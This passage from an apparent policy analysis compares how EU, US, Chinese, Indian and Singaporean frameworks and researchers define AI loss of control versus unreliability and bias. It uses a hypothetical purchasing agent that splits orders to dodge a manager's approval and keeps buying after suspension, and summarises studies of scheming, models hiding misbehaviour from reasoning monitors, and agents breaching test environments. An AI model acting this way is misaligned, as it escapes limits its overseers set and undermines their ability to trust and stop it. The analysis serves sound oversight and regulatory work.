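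The word "reliably" sets a demanding standard, because people cannot reliably shut down a model that obeys only nine shutdown commands out of ten. Suppose a widely used model ignored such commands for an hour, at thousands of companies, until its developer fixed the fault. This could be a loss of control under the Code, but not under Bengio and colleagues' definition, because the developer regained control quickly and easily.

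The Code still covers only systemic risks, however, so a failed off switch is not enough by itself. The purchasing agent that kept ordering over a weekend would be far too minor to qualify. Bengio and colleagues exclude minor events based on how hard it is to regain control, while the EU excludes them based on how far the harm could spread. The EU's test is more practical for a regulator because a developer can check whether its model obeys commands today, but can only guess how difficult recovery would be in a scenario that has never happened.

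The Code mixes the categories again in its list of possible sources of risk, a level below the four risks that developers must always assess. The list includes misalignment with human intent and power-seeking alongside hallucination, bias and unreliability.

### Which EU duties apply now

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also applies to companies that do not sign the Code, but they have to show by other means that they comply. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

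The high-risk rules take effect later. Articles 10, 14 and 15 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The version that the European Parliament and the member states agreed on in May 2026 moves the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

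On that timetable, the developer of a very capable model must already assess whether people could lose control of it, while the provider of a recruitment tool has another year before the Act requires the tool to meet a standard of accuracy or have a stop button. Equality and data protection law apply to the tool in the meantime, but the EU is now enforcing its rules on the more speculative risk before those on the more familiar one. The delay caused this order. Under the original timetable, most of the high-risk duties would have taken effect in the same month as the Commission's power to fine model developers.

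The table compares the definitions and headings in each text.

| Text | What loss of control means | Place of reliability | Place of bias | Does recovery matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced agents | "Product functionality issues", under malfunctions | Own heading, under malfunctions | Not expressly |
| Bengio, January 2025 | Systems operate outside anyone's control | Own heading, under malfunctions | Own heading, under malfunctions | Yes: "no clear path" to regaining control |
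| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Systems operate outside anyone's control | Own heading, under malfunctions; includes today's unintended behaviour | No heading; outside the scope | Yes: "extremely costly or impossible" |
| United Nations, July 2026 | No formal definition; an alignment risk that grows with agents' autonomy | Factual errors discussed separately; "reliability" in the title of one domain | An alignment risk and a human rights issue | Not stated |
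| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Advanced systems operate outside human control, including when people cede it | Mainly under the development of systems | No heading | Yes: "no clear path" to regaining control |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Term not used in Articles 14 and 15; people must be able to oversee and stop the system | Article 15, as accuracy and robustness | Mainly Article 10, on data | No |
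| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A possible source of systemic risk | A possible source of systemic risk | No |

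## How do the United States, China, India and Singapore treat them?

The national texts on these risks in the United States, China, India and Singapore are mostly voluntary guidance, along with a pledge and two American bills, whereas the EU's rules bind the companies they cover. Companies and officials still use the national texts to decide what to look for, so the headings can affect whether they check for loss of control, unreliability or both. Singapore's guidance on AI agents separates the two most clearly. The main American guidance covers reliability at length but has no heading for loss of control, while a bill in the US Senate defines loss of control so broadly that it includes ordinary errors.

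### NIST puts the off switch under safety

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a part of the framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The first is that a system is "valid and reliable". NIST calls this a necessary condition for trustworthiness and draws it as the base of a diagram, with most of the other characteristics resting on it. The other six are safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explanations that people can follow; privacy protection; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

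NIST uses an international standard's definition of reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. This is close to Leveson's engineering definition. NIST defines accuracy as how close a system's results come to the true values, and robustness as the ability to maintain performance in many circumstances, including uses nobody planned for. It covers bias separately, under fairness, and divides it into systemic bias in institutions and society, statistical bias in data and algorithms, and bias in how the people who build and use a system think.

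NIST covers control under "safe". It lists several practical ways to make a system safer, including the ability to shut the system down, modify it or intervene when it deviates from "intended or expected functionality". On this account, an off switch is a safeguard, and losing it makes other dangers worse. NIST also mentions human intervention under reliability, as a remedy for errors that a system cannot detect or correct itself.

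None of NIST's seven characteristics clearly requires an agent to stay within the authority people gave it. When the repair firm's purchasing agent orders the wrong bearings, it fails on validity and reliability. When it splits an order to avoid asking the manager, the right parts arrive, so it does well on accuracy. NIST defines an unsafe state as one that endangers "human life, health, property, or the environment", and splitting the order hardly does that. Security mainly covers attacks and unauthorised access to a system, while accountability and transparency mostly concern the information people have about it.

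In its 2023 framework, NIST recognises that a system can have one good quality and lack another, such as a secure system that is unfair or an accurate one that is opaque. Its examples do not include an accurate system that exceeds the limits set for it, but few companies were letting language models spend money at the time. NIST is now revising the framework.

NIST has also started work on AI agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested public comments on how to secure them. The request covered attacks such as prompt injection, as well as models that exploit gaps in their instructions or pursue misaligned objectives even when nobody has tampered with them. In February the Center announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to give agents identities and authorisation. This work comes closer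 to the idea of authorised scope than the seven characteristics do, although it treats the problem as a security one.

### The Generative AI Profile and advice from GovAI researchers

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile, supplements the 2023 framework. It lists twelve risks that, according to the online summary *NIST AI 600-1*, are unique to generative AI or become worse with it. Loss of control is not among them. The twelve are confabulation (NIST's word for hallucination), harmful bias and homogenization, weapons information, violent or hateful content, obscene or abusive content, data privacy, environmental impacts, the way people and AI work together, information integrity, information security, intellectual property, and the supply chain.

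In May 2024, *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) suggested that NIST add six risks, including "accident risks" and "loss of control risks" as separate entries. The paper was written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, but gave their own views and not the organisation's. Accidents come from unintended model behaviour, often because of poor design, a lack of reliability, or premature integration into other systems. Loss of control means that people may no longer be able to keep meaningful control over the development and actions of advanced, autonomous systems. NIST reworded several headings in the final version but kept the number of risks at twelve.

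They care about how the list divides risks because a company may assign each risk to a person who is accountable for managing it, and if two entries overlap, it is unclear who should handle a given problem. Murray and colleagues also advised NIST to define risks more narrowly. For instance, the draft's entry on how people and AI work together combined people's unwillingness to trust automated systems with models' capacity to deceive, although training staff to trust a good tool is different work from testing a model for deception.

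Their own additions don't fully pass this test. They describe "persuasion and deception" as a risk that could lead to fraud, election tampering or "losing control of AI systems", which overlaps with two other entries they propose. They also want NIST to distinguish a risk from the absence of a safeguard. That advice could support NIST's decision to treat shutdown as a safety measure, since a missing off switch does no damage by itself. But their proposed loss-of-control entry also covers what may happen after control is lost, such as an AI system pursuing aims that conflict with people's intentions and causing significant economic damage.

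### The Hawley-Blumenthal definition

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The bill would create a programme at the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

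The testers would collect data on how likely each system is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". One type of incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines in seven clauses, any one of which is enough. The table summarizes each clause and gives a minor case it could cover if read literally.

| Clause | What the AI system does | A minor case |
|---|---|---|
| A | Behaves contrary to its instruction or programming | The purchasing agent orders the wrong size of bearing |
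| B | Deviates from rules that people established | A chatbot writes 120 words when the limit is 100 |
| C | Alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorisation | An agent raises its own spending limit by one pound |
| D | Operates beyond the scope people intended | A shop's chatbot helps a customer with homework |
| E | Pursues goals different from those people intended | A game-playing agent heads for the coin's old location |
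| F | Subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms | An agent deletes a line from the log its manager reads |
| G | Otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity" | None, because the clause requires harm to humanity |

Clause A is the broadest. It could cover an ordinary software bug, although "programming" is an odd fit, because faulty code usually does exactly what the programmer wrote and not what she meant. "Instruction" covers more cases. An agent that orders a different size of bearing from the one a mechanic requested has behaved contrary to its instruction. The bill does not define "operators", so a court might have to decide whether the mechanic is one, but the firm that runs the agent almost certainly is.

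Whether the clause covers a hallucination also depends on what somebody wrote beforehand. If a law firm tells its AI research assistant to cite only real cases, an invented precedent breaks that instruction. If the firm took this for granted and never wrote it down, the invented precedent might fall outside the clause, even though it would do the same damage.

Clause B covers the split order if the approval rule applies to the whole purchase. An agent that breaks a spending rule has exceeded its authority, and a definition of loss of control could reasonably include that. But the clause does not distinguish rules that limit an agent's power from rules about style or format.

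Clause D of the US bill refers to the scope people "intended", not the scope they authorised. A shop's chatbot that helps with homework may be operating beyond its intended scope without breaking any limit. NIST would count good performance in an unplanned use as robustness, so the same behaviour could be a strength under NIST's definition and a loss-of-control scenario under the bill.

Clauses C, E and F are closer to what most writers mean by loss of control. C covers a system that rewrites its own limits, E covers misalignment, and F covers resistance to oversight. Whether clause F applies can depend on the cause. It applies if the purchasing agent keeps ordering after its suspension because it worked around the suspension. But "subverts" is a strange word for a software fault that stopped the suspension message from arriving, and clause A would probably cover that fault.

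Only clause G requires harm. Clauses A to F do not mention it, and requiring it in C or F would be odd, since regulators presumably want to know about a disabled safety constraint before anyone gets hurt. A lawyer might still argue that clause G's opening word, "otherwise", implies that the earlier clauses also concern unpredictable behaviour that is harmful to humanity, which would narrow the definition considerably.

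The bill treats "scheming behavior" as a separate type of incident from loss of control. The term means behaviour that deceives designers or operators, for example by hiding a system's true capabilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. An incident in which an agent secretly disables its monitor therefore falls under both types, while one in which an agent openly refuses to stop is only loss of control. The bill also counts attempts as incidents.

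There is no entry for false statements or bias. The closest entries are a threat to the "safety or reliability of critical infrastructure", which concerns the reliability of systems such as power grids, and an erosion of civil liberties, competition and labour markets. Most errors could therefore count only as loss-of-control scenarios.

This broad definition does less damage in a testing programme than it would in a law that punished each incident, because testers look for early signs. If they recorded results under each clause instead of as a single total, Congress could still see how many involved resistance to shutdown and how many involved mere mistakes. Stix and colleagues, who compared this definition with others, worry that without a workable definition people may raise false alarms about events that fall short of loss of control. They use the term "deviations" for events that cause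 some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. All three of the purchasing agent's failures would be deviations on their scale but could be loss-of-control scenarios under the U.S. Senate bill.

By contrast, the more recent *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated July 2026, does not define loss of control. It lists "loss of control of such model" among its critical safety incidents, a term that state reporting laws also use. The bill counts a model evading the control of its developer or user as a "catastrophic risk" only where that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Loss of control as a critical safety incident has no such threshold. Read literally, it could cover an hour in which a developer could not stop its model, even if nothing else went wrong.

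### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the accord's text under a slightly altered title. The text does not contain the terms "loss of control", "hallucination", "bias" or "reliability".

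The companies accept responsibility for making sure that their technology "behaves as intended". Taken literally, this is the same broad standard that Bengio and colleagues use to define reliability, and it covers both wrong answers and refusals to shut down. Under the accord's more specific terms, internal controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects this last commitment, which concerns unauthorised action, with recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments.

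Each company also agreed to have an internal team check the controls, an outside auditor assess them, and an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it also gives the auditors no testing methods. One auditor could therefore count factual errors while another tested whether a model stays out of systems it should not enter, and both could report on whether the technology was "operating as intended".

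The wording had already shifted by 3 December, when officials met the companies to discuss implementation. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House now described controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". Unexpected behaviour is not the same as unintended behaviour, because a developer that has seen a model break out of a test environment several times may well expect the next attempt without intending it. The companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Those standards could settle which behaviour the controls must cover.

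### China: loss of control as a distant risk and a present one

China's main government text is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released with the country's cyber emergency centre in September 2025. It is guidance, not law. It distinguishes risks inherent in the technology, risks from its use, and wider risks to society that follow from its use. It puts unreliable output, weak robustness and bias in the first category, as flaws in models and algorithms, and AI escaping human control in the third, among ethical concerns. The framework describes systems that might one day acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power over people.

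The Chinese framework separates the two risks partly by time. It treats bad output as a defect of present models and loss of control as mostly a future risk. An agent that breaks a spending limit today fits neither description well. Although loss of control appears near the end of a list, the second version also made preventing it a general principle, alongside trustworthy use, which gives it more weight than its position suggests.

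The framework also uses "loss of control" to mean the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons beyond the people who should have it. In this sense, people lose control of information, and an AI system that provides it may be doing what its user asked. The Pentagon's 2012 directive created a similar ambiguity by using the phrase for weapons that fall into an enemy's hands.

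A second Chinese text, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), separates the two categories more clearly. It comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. This voluntary guide for developers of the most capable models lists four kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Loss of control means that systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it, whether because people gradually give up oversight or because a system actively undermines it. Accidents come from operational failures, a model's misjudgements or human mistakes in places where one failure can spread, such as critical infrastructure.

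The guide concerns severe harm, so what it calls an accident is far more serious than a wrong order for bearings. But the guide does establish that an error can be catastrophic without any loss of control. A model that misreads sensor data and shuts down a power grid may be following its instructions as well as it can, and its operators may be able to switch it off at any time.

The two organisations have put more work into loss of control than into accidents. For a companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai laboratory tested models in seven areas. Several concern loss of control, such as self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research, and others concern misuse, such as cyberattacks. None covers accidents, perhaps because accidents depend on where people deploy a model, so a laboratory can learn little about them by testing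 the model alone.

Turning government frameworks into a checklist for companies can also merge separate entries. In *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, Leone de Castris compared two international standards, NIST's framework and a Chinese safety governance framework, and combined them in a single table. The row for the algorithm and model lists a lack of reliability and robustness among the sources of risk, and both inaccurate outputs and "lack of full control over the model" among the hazards. A company using this row would know to worry about both hazards, but not that they might need different tests.

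Leone de Castris makes a related distinction elsewhere, between frameworks that aim to ensure that products work as expected and those that aim to prevent harm to people and society. He notes that the methods for these two aims may differ. This is close to Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety.

### India: control and bias, but no heading for ordinary errors

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* in November 2025. They recommend relying mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and one of their seven guiding principles favours innovation over restraint. They group risks under six headings: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control, and national security.

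India's guidelines list loss of control and bias separately, but have no heading for plain inaccuracy. They mention inaccurate data as a cause of discriminatory decisions, for example about jobs. A chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong medical advice would be harder to classify. The guidelines' principle on safety and resilience could still cover such errors, and consumer law can apply to a defective service.

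To address loss of control, the guidelines recommend human oversight at critical decision points, but recognise that this cannot work everywhere. In algorithmic trading, a system acts too fast for a person to approve each step, so they suggest circuit breakers, automated checks and limits built into the system. A circuit breaker stops mistaken trades as well as unauthorised ones, so, like the EU's stop button, it also protects people from unreliability.

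### Singapore: erroneous, unauthorised and biased actions

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that use agents, and is separate from the Singapore Consensus, which sets priorities for researchers. The framework divides the harm agents can cause into five kinds: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems.

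An erroneous action is a wrong one, such as booking an appointment for the wrong date or writing faulty code. An unauthorised action is one outside the agent's permitted scope, and the framework's example is an agent that acts without seeking the human approval that company policy requires. Biased actions include unfairly favouring some suppliers or job applicants. The framework therefore has different names for the wrong bearings and the split order, while NIST's characteristics and the Hawley-Blumenthal definition do not.

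The definition of an unauthorised action doesn't depend on why the agent acted, whether anyone was harmed, or how hard it would be to regain control, so it is easy to apply. A firm can compare the agent's log with its purchasing policy.

The guidance on testing follows the same division. It recommends checking whether an agent completes its task accurately and, separately, whether it complies with policy and sends decisions to a person when it should. Before deployment, organisations should also restrict which tools and data an agent can reach and make sure they can take it offline if it malfunctions.

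The five kinds still overlap. An agent that deletes a company's live database by mistake has acted erroneously, has probably exceeded its authority, and has certainly disrupted a connected system. The list also has no entry for an agent that people cannot stop. An agent that orders parts after being suspended and one that skips a single approval are both acting without authority, but the second is much easier to deal with. Singapore's framework covers rule-breaking by agents that people can still control, which Bengio and colleagues left out, and leaves the more extreme cases to other texts.

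The table groups the texts by pattern and gives the most likely place in each for two of the purchasing agent's failures.

| Pattern | Text | Wrong bearings | Split order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate categories | Singapore's agentic AI framework | Erroneous action | Unauthorised action |
| Separate categories | China's Framework 2.0 | Flaw in the model's output | No obvious place |
| Separate categories | Shanghai and Concordia framework | Too minor; an accident if severe | Too minor |
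| Control and bias, but not ordinary error | India's guidelines | No heading | Loss of control, if anything |
| Reliability, but not control | AI Risk Management Framework | Valid and reliable | No obvious place |
| Reliability, but not control | Generative AI Profile | Confabulation, if the agent invented a detail | No obvious place |
| One standard for both | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Loss-of-control scenario | Loss-of-control scenario |
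| One standard for both | White House accord | Not behaving "as intended" | Not behaving "as intended" |
| Control, without a definition | FRONTIER Act | No heading | Unclear |

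## By what test can a failure be sorted into one category or the other?

Governments and researchers often put the same failure under different headings because they use different tests. The test in Singapore's framework for AI agents is whether anyone had permitted the action, while Bengio and colleagues consider how hard it would be to regain control. This section compares five possible tests by applying each to three variants of the purchasing agent's failure. The agent orders the wrong bearings (variant A), splits an order to avoid asking the manager (variant B), or goes on ordering after its suspension (variant C).

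### Was the action within the authorised scope?

Under this test, a failure is a control failure if the agent did something the responsible people had not permitted, and a reliability failure if it kept to its permissions but did the job badly. Variant A is therefore a reliability failure, and variants B and C are control failures.

The test works only if the firm keeps the agent's limits separate from its instructions. The mechanic asked for one size of bearing, so in a sense nobody authorised the agent to buy another. If that made the purchase unauthorised, every error would be a control failure. The broadest clauses of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill have this problem.

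The limits must also exist before the event. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that people can easily reconstruct an intention afterwards, so almost any harmful result can count as "unintended". He compares this with negligence law, where courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time. In variant B, the firm had already decided that its 500-pound limit covered purchases split into several orders. Without that rule, the agent would have stayed within its scope, however annoyed the manager was.

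An agent can also act outside its scope by accident. Suppose that in variant A a slow website led the agent to submit its 300-pound order twice. The purchase would total 600 pounds without a manager's approval, and the log would show two orders, each below the limit, just as in variant B. This failure would be both an error and an unauthorised action.

*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives a more destructive example, in which an agent assigned to fix a storage overflow deletes a live service's production database. If the agent was still trying to free up space, it took an unauthorised action in pursuit of an authorised objective. If it had abandoned the storage problem and set out to destroy data, its objective had changed. The scope test cannot distinguish these cases, because the command is identical and unauthorised in both.

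### Was the cause misalignment or a pure malfunction?

Stix and colleagues divide malfunctions into misalignment and pure malfunctions, which have some other cause. In their example of a pure malfunction, two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, explained the word "distribute" when users asked about one very rare string of characters.

Stix and colleagues count failures that start with reliability problems as pure malfunctions, which they distinguish from misalignment. They think a pure malfunction could also trigger a loss of control, so they do not use this distinction to classify misalignment as a control problem and everything else as a reliability problem.

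Variant A is probably a pure malfunction, such as a misread part number. The test cannot classify B or C without more information, because a misunderstanding or a software fault could produce the same purchase records as deliberate evasion.

The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, separates general mistakes from harm that an agent deliberately planned, in order to find safety problems that greater capability will not solve on its own. A more capable purchasing agent would presumably misread fewer part numbers, but it might also get better at avoiding the manager.

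Researchers often look for the cause of a failure in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes a scenario in which a model can enter an override code that prevents a person's rescue. An automated grader reads the transcript and marks the behaviour as harmful if the model understood the code. If the model thought the code would send help, the death is "tragic but not murderous", even though the act and its result are the same.

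Graders have trouble sorting failures without considering the model's behaviour. *ConflictBench* (2026) tries to determine whether a model failed for lack of ability or because of its values. It instructs its grader to ignore the model's actions and read only its reasoning, but its detailed criteria bring the actions back in, for example by treating a late shift towards self-preservation as a failure of values.

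Written reasoning can also mislead. Großmann cites research showing that models may learn to conceal misbehaviour when developers train them against a monitor that reads their reasoning. He also cites other work in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew about it.

Even candid reasoning may not reveal an aim. *Strained Coherence* (2026) describes coding agents that point out a conflict and then act as though they had not. One agent had to reconstruct a diagram of linked variables in which no arrow could lead into a certain variable. It reversed the arrows that broke this rule, so its answer met the wording of the constraint without resolving the conflict. The agent had noticed the problem, so this was not just a misunderstanding, but nothing suggests it was pursuing a plan of its own.

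Some researchers avoid the difficulty by defining misalignment through behaviour. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, count even a single action against a user's intentions or company policy as misalignment, and reserve "scheming" for cases that also involve concealment. Variant B is misaligned by that definition, whatever the agent was trying to do. The definition is much easier to apply, but mostly because it drops the cause test and returns to the scope test.

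### Could people still stop it and undo the damage?

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Eurasia Review about military systems, proposes another test, based on whether people could still intervene. Whenever a system goes beyond its authorised scope in a way that matters, the people responsible must be able to block, halt or limit its actions in the time the mission allows. If they can't, control has failed for that operation, and nobody has to prove that the machine meant to defy anyone.

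The piece distinguishes three findings. Evidence that a system exceeded its authority establishes a boundary violation, and evidence that people could not contain it in time establishes a failure of operational control. If the evidence is missing or unreliable, control is "unverified", and the organisation should reduce the system's permissions in proportion to the uncertainty.

By this standard, variant A is not even a boundary violation. Variant B is one, but the firm could have switched the agent off at any time. The classification of variant C depends on which way of stopping the agent counts. Suspending it did not work, but cancelling the card probably would have. If the firm's only evidence that the agent has stopped is the agent's own report, control is unverified.

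Timing matters too, because people need time to detect the problem, decide what to do, intervene, and confirm that the intervention worked. If the supplier in variant C ships the orders on Saturday and the firm discovers them on Monday, the firm's ability to cancel the card makes no difference to those orders.

Reversibility is a poor guide to the category, though. If the supplier in variant A does not accept returns, the firm cannot undo the purchase, but it never lost control of the agent. In variant C, the suspension still failed even if the supplier takes everything back and the damage is undone. Stix and colleagues similarly define persistence as the difficulty of interrupting a harm already under way. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which does not require standing the fallen ones back up.

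The answer also depends as much on the agent's surroundings as on the agent. The same agent might be easy to stop when it pays with a company card and impossible to stop in time when it pays by instant bank transfer. The answer is therefore more useful to a firm choosing safeguards than to a developer who wants to know whether something is wrong with the model. And if nobody tried to stop the agent, investigators can't tell from the incident record whether an attempt would have succeeded.

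### How severe and persistent was the harm?

Stix and colleagues rank failures in three degrees. The lowest is the deviation, which is fairly easy to contain. The other two count as loss of control:

- A bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
- A strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

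They want laws and policy discussions to distinguish all three, because confusing them could lead people to overreact to minor failures and underprepare for serious ones.

The degrees come from scenarios that other people had written. A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including those in the EU's Code of Practice and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Twelve were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost, which served as a proxy for both severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence.

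Many of the estimates are rough. In one scenario, an AI system drastically slows American hospitals, ports and infrastructure. Stix and colleagues estimated the cost by imagining that Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria had struck the entire country, which gave a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. For human extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth and an older estimate that valued each life at $50,000, which gave $543.5 trillion.

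The line between a deviation and a bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in losses. This threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. Of the twelve scenarios, eight were classed as bounded loss of control and four, all extinctions, as strict loss of control. Because none was a deviation, Stix and colleagues infer that people do not normally use "loss of control" for smaller events.

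That inference has some support, because the Hawley-Blumenthal definition would have admitted quite minor events. But people who write scenarios about the future of AI have little reason to describe an unapproved order for bearings, so the absence of small cases may reflect what they find worth describing more than what the term means.

Both axes of the resulting graph run from 0 to 100, according to this formula:

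score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The scale is logarithmic, running from 0 for a loss of $1 to 100 for a loss of $550 trillion. A $300 order scores about 17, and the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62. An economic collapse that Stix and colleagues price at $16.7 trillion, by analogy with the Great Depression, scores about 90, only ten points below human extinction. Each additional point multiplies the cost by the same factor, so distances on the graph are a poor guide to how much worse one event is than another. Stix and colleagues call the units arbitrary and the boundaries inexact.

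A more serious limitation is that the paper uses the same dollar figure for both axes. Every scenario therefore lies on the diagonal, and the graph cannot distinguish a severe but brief event from a mild but persistent one. Variant C is a small example of the second kind. The paper lists such cases as a subject for future research.

All three variants are deviations by this test, which cannot distinguish between them because it ranks failures by size rather than kind. A simple error that blacked out a large region could easily cause more than $1.4 billion in damage without any loss of control. Stix and colleagues selected their scenarios for loss of control before they measured the harm, so they did not design the scale to make that selection.

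### Are the errors scattered or consistently directed?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look at how a system's errors vary when it repeats the same task. They contrast a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal with one that is a "hot mess", whose failures serve no goal at all. To measure the difference, they split error into two parts:

error = (statistical bias)² + variance

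incoherence = variance ÷ error

Statistical bias is the distance between a system's average result and the correct one. It does not mean unfairness to groups of people. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Incoherence runs from 0, where the system makes the same error every time, to 1, where its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose the firm asks each of two agents, on four occasions, to buy 20 bearings. The error is the average squared difference between the number bought and 20.

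| | Quantities ordered | Average | (Statistical bias)² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 23, 25, 23, 25 | 24 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 0.06 |
| Second agent | 17, 25, 17, 25 | 21 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 0.94 |

The two agents have the same total error, but the first always buys too many bearings, while the second sometimes buys too many and sometimes too few. A rule based on this difference would class scattered errors as reliability failures and consistent errors as misalignment, and therefore as loss of control.

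Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, and for multiple choice they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities.

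The most robust finding was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but an agent can't average purchases it has already made, such as the bearings.

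Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for their finding that answers are more scattered after long reasoning. A long argument can make more answers seem plausible than a short one can, so the scatter may come from the questions rather than the models.

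The bigger problem for sorting failures is that a system can err consistently without resisting anyone. The blogger RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that statistical bias from a lack of ability differs from statistical bias that reflects what a system tends to pursue. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as highly coherent under the paper's measure. In replies to the post, the paper's authors accepted this point and said "coherence" had been a confusing name for consistency across repeated attempts. They maintained that a deceptive system would show up as statistical bias, because it would keep achieving an outcome people did not want. They may well be right, but it does not follow that consistent errors usually come from deceptive systems.

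Other research suggests that many do not. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which covers 11 model families, finds that a model that fails every attempt at a task tends to take the same wrong path each time. The paper treats this as a sign of limited ability. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a system in commercial use that repeatedly mishandled inputs with several near-identical matches. Each later step built on the original mistake and made the result look more consistent, and nobody noticed for several days.

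Varied results do not rule out loss of control either. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that a perfectly coherent model can vary its output, for instance because it is indifferent between several answers. An agent whose purpose was always to avoid the manager might split one order and put the next through a second account.

Variance can also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a forum post, suggests that a model may lose track of an instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or have the wrong values. It proposes testing whether the failure disappears when the instruction is repeated just before the decision, or when the model has an explicit way to ask for more information. In variant B, the firm could remind the agent of the approval rule just before each purchase. If the agent then asked the manager, it had probably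 lost track of the rule before. This test is only a proposal, but it would provide some evidence about the cause without relying on the model's explanation of its behavior.

The pattern test does badly on all three variants. If a faulty catalogue entry makes the agent in variant A choose the same wrong size every time, the test classifies a data error as misalignment. In variant B the right bearings arrive, so there is no error to divide unless the firm measures approvals instead of parts. In variant C, a broken connection between the suspension button and the agent would produce a consistent failure, which the test would also classify as misalignment. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can show about open-ended goals and hidden objectives.

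### Bias, sycophancy, reward hacking and prompt injection

Social bias can persist in a system that works as its designers planned. Suppose an employer asks for a recruitment tool that reproduces its past hiring decisions, and those decisions favoured men. The tool ranks applicants, as the employer permitted, and the employer can switch it off at any time. It has no aim that differs from the employer's, and nothing in it has malfunctioned. Only the pattern test would classify this failure as misalignment, because the tool's errors consistently favour one group.

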